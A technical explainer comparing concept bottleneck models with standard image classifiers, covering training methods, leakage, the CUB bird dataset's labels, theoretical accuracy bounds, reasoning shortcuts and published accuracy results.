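# Concept bottleneck models compared with standard classifiers: accuracy, error correction and interpretability

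## What a concept bottleneck model is and how it is tested

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is an image classifier that works in two stages. It first predicts a fixed list of human-readable attributes, called concepts, such as "black wing" or "hooked bill". It then predicts the label, such as the species of a bird, using only those concept predictions. A standard classifier predicts the label directly from the image, without assigning named concepts to its intermediate layers.

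*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its present name and form. One intended user is a radiologist who grades knee x-rays with a model's help. She may want to check whether the model scored the joint space as too narrow, or to enter that the x-ray shows a bone spur and see whether the grade changes. A standard classifier lets her do neither. A CBM lets her do both, but it needs concept labels for training, and anything in the image that the list of concepts omits should never reach the second stage. Researchers therefore compare CBMs with standard classifiers on accuracy, and also test whether the concept layer lets users understand and correct predictions.

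### Origins

The two-stage idea predates the name "concept bottleneck model". Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) used it in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 classifiers for describable traits such as age, hair colour and eyeglasses, ran them all on both faces, and passed the two lists of scores to a final classifier that answered "same" or "different". On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions, this system's error rate was about 24 per cent lower than that of the best earlier method.

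In the same year, *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) used attributes to recognise kinds of animal that were absent from the training set. A person describes the new animal by its attributes, and detectors trained on other animals detect those attributes in images. The paper's dataset, Animals with Attributes, has over 30,000 images of 50 animal classes, with 85 attributes.

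Neither system was an end-to-end neural network, which learns all the steps from pixels to answer together. Such networks soon became more accurate than the attribute models, and Koh and colleagues say this led to the widespread belief that a model must be less accurate to be interpretable in terms of concepts. Researchers then used attribute bottlenecks mainly where training examples were scarce. Around 2018 they began using them again, now built from deep networks, for particular tasks such as diagnosing retinal disease.

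In 2020, Koh and colleagues added a general method for turning any end-to-end network into a concept bottleneck model (CBM). One layer is resized to have one neuron per concept, and a training penalty pushes each neuron's output to match its concept. They reported accuracy comparable to that of standard classifiers, and the field grew quickly. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 works on CBMs, of which two date from 2020, 11 from 2023 and 50 from 2025. Over 80 per cent of them deal only with images. Instead of relying on people to label the concepts, many recent ones use a language model to propose them and a vision-language model such as CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, to detect them.

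### One photograph through the model

In the notation of Koh and colleagues, $x$ is the image, $c$ the list of its $k$ true concept values and $y$ its true label. The model is a composition of two functions:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x)).$$

The concept predictor $g$ maps the image to $k$ concept scores, and the label predictor $f$ maps those scores to a label. The hats mark predictions. Only $g$ takes the image as input.

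Suppose the bird model of Koh and colleagues receives a photograph of a raven. The software crops the picture to its centre and scales it to 299 by 299 pixels. The picture then goes through the backbone, a pretrained image network that the rest of the model builds on. Here the backbone is Inception-v3, pretrained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. Its last layer outputs 112 logits, one for each concept. A logit is a score that can take any value, and the logistic function $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ turns it into a probability. For example, a logit of 3 for "black wing" gives a probability of about 0.95, and a logit of −2 for "large" gives about 0.12.

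The label predictor in this model is a single linear layer. For each of 200 species, it multiplies every concept score by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. The model predicts the species with the highest total, and a person can see how much each concept contributed to that species' lead over another. Suppose the scores for black plumage, black bill and medium size are high, and the model predicts "crow". If a person sees that the bird in the picture is large and corrects the size, the model recomputes the totals and may then predict "raven". *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) uses this pair of birds to show how changing one concept, with all others held constant, can explain a prediction.

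Editing a concept in a concept bottleneck model can change the predicted label because the model predicts the label from the concepts alone. Other networks predict concepts alongside the label, as a second output from the same image features. Editing the size in such a network doesn't change the species prediction, which never used it. The same holds for concepts that a researcher recovers from a standard classifier with a linear probe, a simple linear classifier fitted to a network's internal values to test what they contain. A probe may show that the values encode "large", but Koh and colleagues point out that it remains unclear how to alter them so that only this concept changes.

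### Training the two parts

Each training example consists of an image $x^{(i)}$, its concepts $c^{(i)}$ and its label $y^{(i)}$. Let $L_Y$ be the loss on the label, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and $L_{C_j}$ the loss on concept $j$. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of choosing $f$ and $g$.

Independent training fits the two parts separately, each on true data:

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)});\, c_j^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)});\, y^{(i)}\big).$$

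The label predictor thus learns from perfect concept values and meets the imperfect ones that $\hat{g}$ produces only when the model goes into use.

Sequential training fits $\hat{g}$ in the same way, freezes it, and then fits the label predictor to its output:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x^{(i)}));\, y^{(i)}\big).$$

Here $f$ can adapt to the habits of $\hat{g}$. If the scores for belly colour are unreliable, it can give them less weight.

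Joint training fits both parts at once, on a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)}));\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)});\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big], \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

Now the label loss also acts on $g$, so the concept scores themselves can shift in whatever direction helps with the species. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much a concept error costs relative to a label error. When $\lambda$ is very large, the concept loss alone decides what $g$ becomes and $f$ has to make do with the result, which is sequential training. When $\lambda$ shrinks towards 0, the second term disappears and what remains is

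$$\arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)}));\, y^{(i)}\big),$$

the objective of a standard classifier. The network still has a layer with 112 neurons, but nothing ties any of them to "black wing". A CBM and a standard classifier are in this sense two ends of one scale, and a jointly trained model can sit anywhere between them.

Any result about joint models therefore depends on the choice of $\lambda$. Koh and colleagues chose the value that gave the highest label accuracy on held-out images while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 0.01 for birds and 1 for knee x-rays. On the x-rays, a weight of 0.01 left the scores poorly aligned with the concepts, so a value chosen for one task does not carry over to another. Their control was a standard classifier that kept the narrow 112-neuron layer, and they also trained one without that layer, which performed about the same. A gap between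 the CBM and the control therefore has to come from the concept loss rather than the layer's width.

### Hard scores, soft scores and leakage

A concept label is either 0 (absent) or 1 (present), but a concept predictor outputs a graded score. In a hard CBM, the label predictor receives only 0s and 1s, which can be obtained by thresholding the predicted probabilities at 0.5. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead sample many lists of 0s and 1s from the predicted probabilities and average the resulting label predictions, which preserves some information about the model's uncertainty. Most published CBMs are soft, meaning that the label predictor receives the graded scores directly, as probabilities or logits.

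Graded scores allow leakage, which is information in a concept's representation beyond what the concept itself means. Havasi and colleagues give the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which apply to both cats and dogs and so should not distinguish them. But suppose the concept predictor gives cats 0.92 for fur and 0.90 for tail, and gives dogs the reverse. The scores correctly indicate that both animals have fur and a tail, yet the label predictor can still separate the animals by checking which score is larger. Leakage raises label accuracy but makes the explanation misleading, because a fur score of 0.92 now partly means "cat". It can also spoil corrections, because a person who confirms the fur by setting its score to 1 erases the difference that the label predictor was using.

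This kind of leakage arises in sequential and joint training, where the label predictor $f$ learns from soft scores. In independent training, $f$ is trained only on true 0s and 1s, so it can't learn to use the extra information in soft scores. Hard scores reduce leakage but don't always eliminate it. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) showed with randomly generated concepts that a long enough list of 0s and 1s can also carry unintended information.

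Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced the concept embedding model (CEM), an extension of the basic design that deliberately widens the bottleneck. A CEM learns two vectors for each concept, $c^+$ for "present" and $c^-$ for "absent", and passes the label predictor the mixture $\hat{p}\,c^+ + (1-\hat{p})\,c^-$, where $\hat{p}$ is the predicted probability that the concept is present. To correct a concept, a person sets $\hat{p}$ to 1 or 0, so the label predictor receives only $c^+$ or only $c^-$.

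A side channel carries information from the image to the label predictor without passing it through the named concepts. The prediction then becomes $f(\hat{c}, z)$, where $z$ is a set of unnamed values. Debot and Marra (2025) note in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* that a side channel can close the accuracy gap with a standard classifier, and that in the extreme case the prediction depends only on $z$.

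Both extensions address the concern that the list of concepts may be incomplete. Completeness is how much of the image's information about the label the concepts capture. If the list is complete, the image $x$ provides no information about the label $y$ beyond what the concepts $c$ already provide.

### The bird dataset

Most of the comparisons use one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with about 60 for most species. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) collected the images through Flickr searches, and workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk removed unsuitable ones. Identifying the species is hard for people too, because some sparrows look nearly the same even to expert bird watchers. Their paper, *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, reports 10.3 per cent accuracy on full photographs with the methods of 2011, compared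 with 0.5 per cent for guessing.

CUB's attributes made it attractive for concept models. Wah and colleagues took them from an online tool for identifying birds. The vocabulary has 28 groups of attributes, most of them describing the colour, pattern or shape of one body part. These groups break down into 312 yes-or-no attributes, including 15 for belly colour. One worker, who was not a bird expert, labelled all 312 attributes for each photograph, which produced about 3.7 million labels in total. The worker also rated each answer on a four-step scale of certainty, from "not observable" to "definitely". Five workers marked the positions of 15 body parts in each image, and the dataset records the median position of each part.

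One person might label a bird's belly "red" and another "rufous", and Koh and colleagues judged the marks too noisy to train on directly. They first took a majority vote within each species: if more than half of the crow pictures have the mark "black wing", every crow counts as having black wings. They then dropped every mark present in fewer than ten species after the vote. That left 112 concepts, and later work on CBMs has largely kept this version of the data.

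The vote replaced instance-level labels, which describe one photograph, with class-level labels, which all photographs of a species share. The "true" concepts of CUB are therefore a table with 200 rows, one per species, and 112 columns, one per concept. A crow whose tail is hidden behind a branch is still labelled with the crow's tail concepts, and females get the same plumage labels as males even in species where the sexes look different. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the table agrees with the original marks on only about 82 per cent of image–concept pairs. They also point out that each species has a unique row, so a model that recognised the species by any means could get every concept right by looking up the row, without detecting any of the concepts in the image.

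Koh and colleagues' second dataset, 36,369 knee x-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, avoids this problem. Radiologists assessed each knee for ten concepts, such as bone spurs and joint-space narrowing, so two knees of the same severity can have different concept values. CUB has nevertheless become the standard visual benchmark for CBMs, according to Saralajew and colleagues.

Caltech, which hosts the CUB dataset, warns that some images in CUB's test set may also be in ImageNet. This overlap could inflate the accuracy of any model whose backbone was pretrained on ImageNet. It matters less when comparing a CBM with a standard classifier that uses the same backbone, because both would have the same advantage.

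### What the tests measure

Task accuracy is the share of test images that receive the right final label. Concept accuracy is the share of individual concept predictions that match the concept labels, and each bird photograph contributes 112 predictions. Many papers report the error, which is one minus the accuracy.

High concept accuracy is easier to reach than it sounds, because most concepts are absent from most birds. Koh and colleagues put the ratio of present to absent at about one to nine. A model that always answered "absent" would be about 90% accurate but useless, so they gave the rarer "present" labels more weight in training. On CUB, predictions are also scored against the class-level table, so a model is marked correct for predicting a "black tail" that the table lists but the picture does not show.

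An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with another, usually the true one, and recomputes the label. Koh and colleagues simulated an expert with a program that looks up the true value in the dataset. They corrected related concepts together, assuming that a person who looks at a wing reports its colour rather than answering a separate question about each possible colour. For hard scores or probabilities, the corrected value is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. Logits have no minimum or maximum, so the experimenters set the corrected logit to the 95th percentile of its values on the training images if the concept is present, and to the 5th if it is absent.

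An intervention changes a concept's predicted value inside the model, and it can help even if the concept doesn't cause the outcome in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of knee swelling, which may accompany severe arthritis without causing it. If a model mistakes a swollen knee for a normal one, it will still tend to grade the arthritis more accurately after someone corrects the swelling value.

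Interpretability has no single agreed measure. Debot and Marra distinguish whether the prediction rests only on values that have a human meaning from whether a person can follow the function that turns those values into a label, as with a linear layer or a short set of logical rules. A model can meet one condition without the other. A CBM whose label predictor is a deep network meets the first, provided nothing leaks, but not the second. A linear layer that takes its answer from one unnamed side-channel neuron meets only the second.

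## What theory says about the cost of predicting through concepts

### Incomplete concepts limit accuracy

A bottleneck must lose accuracy when the image holds information about the label that the concepts lack. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes the condition for avoiding this loss, completeness, as

$$I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0.$$

Here $X$ is the image, $C$ the true concept values and $Y$ the label. The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the image would reduce uncertainty about the label for someone who already knew every concept value.

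Suppose a dataset has four equally likely species: a crow, a gull and two sparrows. The crow and the gull each have their own concept vector, but the sparrows share one. A label predictor that receives the true concepts can always get the crow and the gull right. It receives the same input for both sparrows, so it can do no better than guess between them. The best possible accuracy is

$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = 75\%.$$

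A more flexible label predictor would not help. A standard classifier could still reach 100 per cent if the sparrows look different in the photographs. The CBM could also reach 100 per cent if it had one more concept that separates them.

When species are equally common and each has one fixed concept vector, the highest accuracy possible from concepts alone is the number of distinct vectors divided by the number of species. On CUB this is 100 per cent, because no two of the 200 species have the same vector in the class-level table. It may be lower with the original concept labels for individual photographs. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are usually incomplete in practice, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a later task will need. For example, a model that must recognise reptiles may do badly if its concept list omits "scales".

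The 75 per cent limit applies to true concept values. A trained CBM can exceed it through leakage if its concept scores for the two sparrows differ slightly. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces leakage to the training objective, which requires each unit to predict its concept but does not stop the unit from encoding other information.

A theorem in *VLG-CBM* (2024) shows that a CBM with enough concept scores can match a standard classifier even if its concepts are meaningless. Suppose a backbone outputs $d$ numbers, and the "concepts" are $k$ random weighted sums of them. When a linear label predictor uses these sums to approximate a linear classifier that uses all $d$ numbers, the upper bound on its expected squared error is proportional to $1 - k/d$ and reaches zero at $k = d$.

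Independent training blocks much of this extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga varied the number of training concepts on CUB and found that having few hurt independently trained CBMs more than jointly trained ones. He uses this result to argue that some leakage is useful.

Completeness can also be defined relative to an existing classifier instead of the true label. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) measures it by the smallest error that any function of the concepts can achieve in reproducing the classifier's outputs. That error is zero if the classifier's internal values can be reconstructed exactly from the concepts. Such concepts may still predict the true label poorly, because the classifier itself may be wrong.

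### When concept labels can help

Concepts computed from an image cannot add information that the image lacks. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a standard classifier would therefore do at least as well as a CBM on images like those in training. A CBM can do better when data is limited, because the concept labels give it additional information to learn from.

Koh and colleagues worked out a simple case to help explain why their CBMs beat standard models on knee x-rays. They assumed that the concepts and the label follow

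$$C = XB + \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y = Cb + \varepsilon_2.$$

The input $X$ consists of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers, and $C$ consists of $k$ concepts. $B$ and $b$ are fixed weights. The noise $\varepsilon_1$ has variance $\sigma_C^2$ in each concept, and the noise $\varepsilon_2$ in the label has variance $\sigma_Y^2$. The input affects the label only through the concepts, so the concepts are complete.

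The standard model fits one linear regression from $X$ to $Y$. The independent bottleneck fits one from $X$ to $C$ and another from $C$ to $Y$. Each model's excess error is the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible prediction from $X$. As the number of training examples $n$ goes to infinity, the two excess errors satisfy

$$\frac{\text{excess error of the independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of the standard model}} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma_C^2 + (k/d)\,\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_Y^2}.$$

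The standard model estimates $d$ weights from a label that contains both kinds of noise. The bottleneck uses the noisy label only to estimate the $k$ weights in $b$, and learns the rest from the concept labels. This is why the factor $k/d$ multiplies the label noise.

With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, $\sigma_Y^2 = 1$ and little concept noise ($\sigma_C^2 = 0.1$), the bound is $(0.1 + 0.01)/1.1 = 0.10$, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the standard model's excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the label ($\sigma_C^2 = 1$), the bound rises to $1.01/2 \approx 0.5$. With as many concepts as inputs, the bound is 1 and no longer guarantees the bottleneck an advantage.

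A tenfold advantage in excess error can make little difference to total error. In the low-noise case, the lowest possible error is 1.1. With 5,000 training examples and an input variance of 1, the formulas of Koh and colleagues give an excess of about 0.275 for the standard model and 0.027 for the bottleneck. With 100,000 examples, the excesses fall to about 0.011 and 0.001.

The result depends on three main assumptions:

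- **Linearity.** Both models are linear regressions, whereas an image classifier is a deep network that predicts a category.
- **A well-specified model.** The true relations have exactly the form that the regressions fit, and the concepts are complete. If the concepts missed something relevant, the bottleneck would keep an error that no amount of data could remove.
- **A large sample.** The number of examples must far exceed the number of inputs. Inception-v3 has millions of weights, and CUB has fewer than 12,000 photographs.

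The analysis also assumes a separate set of $n$ examples for each of the bottleneck's regressions, so the bottleneck uses twice as many examples as the standard model.

Hayashi and Sawada (2023), in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, reached a result that seems to point the other way. They studied joint training in a linear network with Bayesian inference, which averages predictions over all plausible weights. The expected error on new data is then approximately $\lambda/n$, where $\lambda$ depends on the model. For a CBM with $N$ inputs, $K$ concepts and $M$ outputs,

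$$\lambda = \tfrac12 (M+N)K.$$

With 1,000 inputs, 10 concepts and one output, $\lambda$ is 5,005. The formula for a standard linear network with 10 hidden units gives 500. But the CBM's figure includes errors in the concepts as well as in the label, while the standard network predicts only the label. Hayashi and Sawada also give a formula for a network that predicts concepts and label together, without a bottleneck. That formula also gives 5,005 for 10 hidden units if all of them are needed. The higher figure in this example therefore comes from predicting the concepts, and does not contradict Koh and colleagues.

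*Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* (Hayashi and Sawada, 2024) proves that the generalization error is lower when only some of the hidden units have concept labels than when all of them do. The unlabelled units can carry information that the concept list omits, but they have no names that a user could read.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, instead penalise information that the concept layer retains about the image, while preserving what helps to predict the label. They derive an upper bound on the error that is lower than the bound for an ordinary CBM if the penalty is weak enough. They compare two kinds of CBM, so the result does not show whether either would beat a standard classifier.

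### Correct labels from the wrong concepts

A model can predict every training label correctly and still learn the wrong meanings for its concepts. Researchers first studied this problem in neuro-symbolic models, in which a neural network detects concepts and logical rules derive the label from them. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts.

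*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. The model may learn to output "red light" whenever it detects either one. The car still stops correctly, so checking its actions against the labels never reveals the mistake. If someone then adds a rule that the car may proceed in an emergency when there are no pedestrians, the model will output "red light" for a pedestrian during an emergency, and the car will drive on.

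In a CBM, the rule that turns concepts into a label is usually learned too, which leaves more room for error. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, studied a model that predicts whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd or even. The intended concepts are the digits, but the model can predict the label correctly from only whether each digit is odd or even. With digits from 0 to 4, they counted 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the model also learns the rule.

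They also proved that shortcuts cannot occur under four conditions. The input must determine the true concepts, the concepts must determine the label, the label predictor must not become more confident when the model spreads probability over several concept vectors, and no deterministic shortcut can fit the training data. Every model that fits the labels as well as possible then has the intended concepts and rule, apart from a harmless renaming of the concepts.

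In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) proved that deciding whether a set of logical constraints rules out shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. They still gave an algorithm that checks a given set of constraints, and tested their approach in eight benchmark domains.

Labelling the concepts directly, as in CUB, prevents the model from swapping their meanings on the labelled data, but the model can still learn the wrong rule for predicting the label from the concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that if two concepts nearly always occur together, the label predictor can use either one, even if only one belongs in the rule.

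The researchers tested this on the digit task by leaving out every training pair with an even digit first and an odd digit second. Without concept labels, a CBM had an F1 score (from 0 to 1) of 0.99 on familiar kinds of pair and 0.01 on the missing kind. A model can fail this way by coding odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, then subtracting the second digit's code from the first digit's. With labels for all the concepts, the CBM scored 0.97 and 0.40. It reached 0.97 on both only when the researchers also trained the label predictor on true concept values. Even with this training, the label predictor scored 0.69 on the missing kind when it received the true digits.

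### Missing concepts that conflict with known ones

How much an incomplete concept list harms prediction also depends on how the missing concepts relate to the listed ones. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the Earth's surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But descending towards the Earth's centre shortens both distances, which makes no sense to the traveller without a concept of depth.

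A missing concept is called "frustrating" when its relations to two known concepts conflict with the relation between those two. In the example, the missing concept, depth, is negatively related to both known distances. This would suggest that the distances rise and fall together, but on the surface they move in opposite directions.

For a model with linear relations and normally distributed concepts, Parisini and colleagues derived the best accuracy that a classifier can reach on a two-way task from the known concepts alone:

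$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan\sqrt{\frac{T_1 + 2T_2 + T_3}{T_4 + \sigma_Y^2}}.$$

$T_1$ is the strength of the signal in the known concepts. $T_3$ is the part of the missing signal that can be predicted from the known concepts through correlation, and $T_4$ is the rest. Frustration acts mainly through $T_2$, which is positive if the correlated part of the missing signal reinforces the known signal and negative if that part opposes the known signal.

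For example, let $T_1 = 1$ and $T_4 + \sigma_Y^2 = 1$. If the missing concepts are unrelated to the known ones, $T_2$ and $T_3$ are zero and the best accuracy is 75 per cent. If $T_3 = 0.25$, the best accuracy is about 79 per cent with $T_2 = 0.25$ but only 73 per cent with $T_2 = -0.25$. A missing concept that is correlated with the known ones can therefore lower accuracy more than an unrelated one.

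In 600 simulated datasets, CBMs were less accurate when the missing concepts were frustrating than when they were unrelated or reinforcing. Standard classifiers were about equally accurate with frustrating and reinforcing concepts, so frustration did not make the task itself harder.

The researchers then looked for frustration in CUB photographs of gulls and terns. One CBM used the concepts "white upperparts" and "gull-like shape", and another added "solid wing pattern". Measured frustration between the first two concepts was higher without the third, but the evidence was weak ($p = 0.0488$). The test measured how the models represented the concepts, so it did not establish that frustration lowers accuracy on real photographs.

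### What theory leaves to experiment

None of these results predicts how far a CBM will fall behind a standard classifier on CUB. The class-level concepts identify every species, so a model that predicted them perfectly would lose no accuracy, but real models make mistakes. If a model predicted each of the 112 concepts correctly 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it would make about three mistakes per photograph and get all 112 right only 3 per cent of the time. How often those mistakes change the predicted species depends on how much the concepts of similar species differ, whether errors occur together, and how the label predictor handles unreliable scores. Experiments are also needed to show how much concept labels help a pretrained deep network and which of the many possible shortcuts it learns.

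## Accuracy with human-labelled concepts

In the original comparison, Koh and colleagues tested CBMs against standard classifiers on two datasets with human-labelled concepts, CUB (bird photographs) and the Osteoarthritis Initiative (knee x-rays). The CBMs were less accurate than the standard classifiers on the bird photographs and slightly more accurate on the x-rays. Some later designs have matched standard classifiers on the bird photographs, but the most successful ones give the label predictor more information than the named concepts contain.

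### The original results

For each task, the models shared a backbone and differed mainly in how they were trained. The x-ray models predict a grade for arthritis severity from 0 to 3. Their error is the root mean square error (RMSE), a typical distance between the predicted and true grades that gives extra weight to large misses.

| Model | Birds: wrong species | Knee x-rays: RMSE |
|---|---|---|
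| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard classifier | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Standard classifier without the narrow layer | 17.3% | 0.443 |
| Multitask network | 16.2% | 0.425 |

The multitask network learns to predict both the concepts and the label, but it does not have to base the label on the concepts.

On bird classification, the joint CBM made about 14 per cent more mistakes than the standard model, and the independent and sequential CBMs made nearly 40 per cent more. These gaps are larger than the variation between training runs. On x-rays, the sequential and joint CBMs had about 5 per cent less error than the standard model. The independent CBM's results varied too much between runs to show whether it was better or worse than the standard model.

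Better concept predictions explain little of the joint CBM's lead over the other CBMs on birds. The joint model got 3.1 per cent of the concepts wrong, and the other two got 3.4 per cent wrong. With 112 concepts, all three models made between three and four concept mistakes per photograph on average, yet the joint model's label error was about four percentage points lower.

Sequential training lets the label predictor adapt to faulty concept scores, but on birds it did no better than independent training. Accuracy improved only with joint training, where the label loss can also change the concept scores, which is one of the conditions that allow leakage. When Koh and colleagues passed probabilities instead of logits to the label predictor, the joint model's error rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent. They suspected that squeezing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 made training harder.

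The CBMs predicted concepts much better than a standard classifier. A linear probe on the standard bird classifier got 9.3 per cent of the concepts wrong, almost three times the CBMs' error rate.

### Does "competitive" describe these numbers?

Koh and colleagues describe the accuracy of CBMs as competitive with that of standard models. This is a fair description of the x-ray results, and of the joint bird model if a drop of 2.4 percentage points is acceptable. But the independent and sequential bird models, the two that learn concept scores without influence from the label loss, were more than six points less accurate than the standard model, which is too large a gap to call competitive.

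The comparison with the standard classifier also mixes two effects: learning from extra concept labels can raise a CBM's accuracy, while having to predict through the concepts can lower it. The multitask network has the extra labels without this restriction, so including it in the comparison helps separate the two effects.

On birds, the extra labels reduced the error from 17.5 to 16.2 per cent. The joint CBM made 23 per cent more mistakes than the network trained with these labels. On x-rays, the extra labels reduced the RMSE from 0.441 to 0.425, and the best CBMs reached 0.418. The difference of 0.007 is within the multitask network's variation between runs. Most of the CBMs' advantage on x-rays could therefore come from the concept labels, and the bottleneck itself may not reduce accuracy.

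The concepts relate more closely to the label in the knee task than in the bird task. Radiologists use the concepts directly when they grade a knee, whereas CUB's concepts identify a species only through a table of typical features. That table distinguishes all the species, so the bird models lose accuracy when they predict those features wrongly.

Koh and colleagues also retrained the models on smaller samples. On x-rays, a sequential CBM trained on about a quarter of the data performed as well as a standard model trained on all of it, which agrees with their linear analysis. They point out that this saving could matter in medicine, because asking a doctor to label more features of an x-ray they must examine anyway may cost less than recruiting another patient.

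The benefit was much smaller on birds. The joint CBM was slightly more accurate than the standard classifier when data were scarce, and both beat the independent and sequential CBMs at every sample size.

### Concept embedding models

A single number per concept gives the label predictor little to work with, especially if the concept list is short. The concept embedding model (CEM) of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replaces that number with a mixture of a "present" vector $c_i^+$ and an "absent" vector $c_i^-$. For each concept $i$, two small layers compute these vectors from the backbone's features. A scoring function, the same for every concept, reads both vectors and gives the probability that the concept is present:

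$$\hat{p}_i = \sigma\big(W_s[c_i^+, c_i^-] + b_s\big).$$

Here $W_s$ and $b_s$ are learned weights. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) uses vectors of 16 numbers. At that size, the label predictor receives 1,792 numbers for each bird photograph instead of 112.

These vectors can encode more than whether a concept is present. If the model assigns striped breasts a probability of $\hat{p}_i = 1$ for two sparrows, the label predictor receives $c_i^+$ for both. The model computes this vector from each photograph, so it can differ between the two birds, and the label predictor can use the difference to separate species that share the concept.

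Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues train the concept predictor and the label predictor jointly. They also use a procedure called RandInt, which prepares the label predictor for user corrections by replacing randomly chosen concept probabilities with their true values during training.

"Concept Embedding Models: Beyond the Accuracy-Explainability Trade-Off" reports that concept embedding models (CEMs) match or exceed the accuracy of standard networks. In a later test by Saralajew and colleagues, a CEM correctly identified 76.9 per cent of CUB birds, compared with 72.6 per cent for a joint CBM. Both models used ResNet-18, a relatively small backbone, and received the full photographs.

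### Modelling concepts that occur together

Using the relations between concepts can also improve accuracy. A basic CBM predicts each concept separately from the image. But a bird with a black crown usually also has a black throat and black underparts, so evidence for one of these features should affect the predictions for the others.

The autoregressive CBM of Havasi and colleagues predicts the concepts in a fixed order. Each prediction depends on the image and on all the earlier concepts:

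$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} p(c_j \mid x, c_1, \ldots, c_{j-1}).$$

A stochastic CBM instead models the concept logits with a multivariate normal distribution, whose covariance matrix gives how strongly each pair of logits varies together. The model can use the same matrix for all images or predict one for each image.

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, represents the relations through a set of typical combinations, such as "black wings and a black body". The model estimates the probability $\pi_m(x)$ that the image belongs to combination $m$, and then predicts the concepts separately within each combination:

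$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_m \pi_m(x) \prod_{j=1}^{k} p(c_j \mid m, x).$$

In Park's comparison, every model that accounts for these relations was at least slightly more accurate on CUB than the basic hard and soft CBMs, which reached 67.3 and 67.5 per cent. The stochastic CBM reached 67.7 per cent with one matrix for all images and 69.9 per cent with a separate matrix for each. The autoregressive model reached 69.2 per cent and the latent class model 72.4 per cent.

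The latent class model also predicted the concepts more accurately, at 96.1 per cent compared with about 95.2 per cent for the basic CBMs, or roughly one fewer mistake per photograph. Its label predictor receives only 0s and 1s, so it gained about five points in label accuracy over the hard CBM without using vectors or graded scores.

### Recent results with the same backbone

A fair test of the bottleneck needs a standard classifier with the same backbone. De Santis and colleagues make this comparison on CUB and on Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), the successor to the animal dataset of Lampert and colleagues. Every model in their image comparison on these datasets uses features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network that they leave unchanged. The standard classifier adds a small neural network to these features. The plain CBM uses hard concept scores and a linear label predictor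 trained on the true concepts.

They also tested a CBM with several linear label predictors. A separate network, the selector, uses the image features to select which predictor to use. To see what happens when the concept list is incomplete, they repeated the tests with only a few groups of bird attributes, including bill shape and head pattern, and with only nine of the animal concepts.

| Dataset and concepts | Standard classifier | Plain CBM | CBM with five label predictors | CEM |
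|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, all 112 concepts | 81.7% | 68.6% | 70.5% | 81.8% |
| CUB, reduced list | 81.3% | 54.6% | 69.1% | 77.7% |
| AwA2, all 85 concepts | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.5% | 97.6% |
| AwA2, nine concepts | 97.6% | 74.2% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
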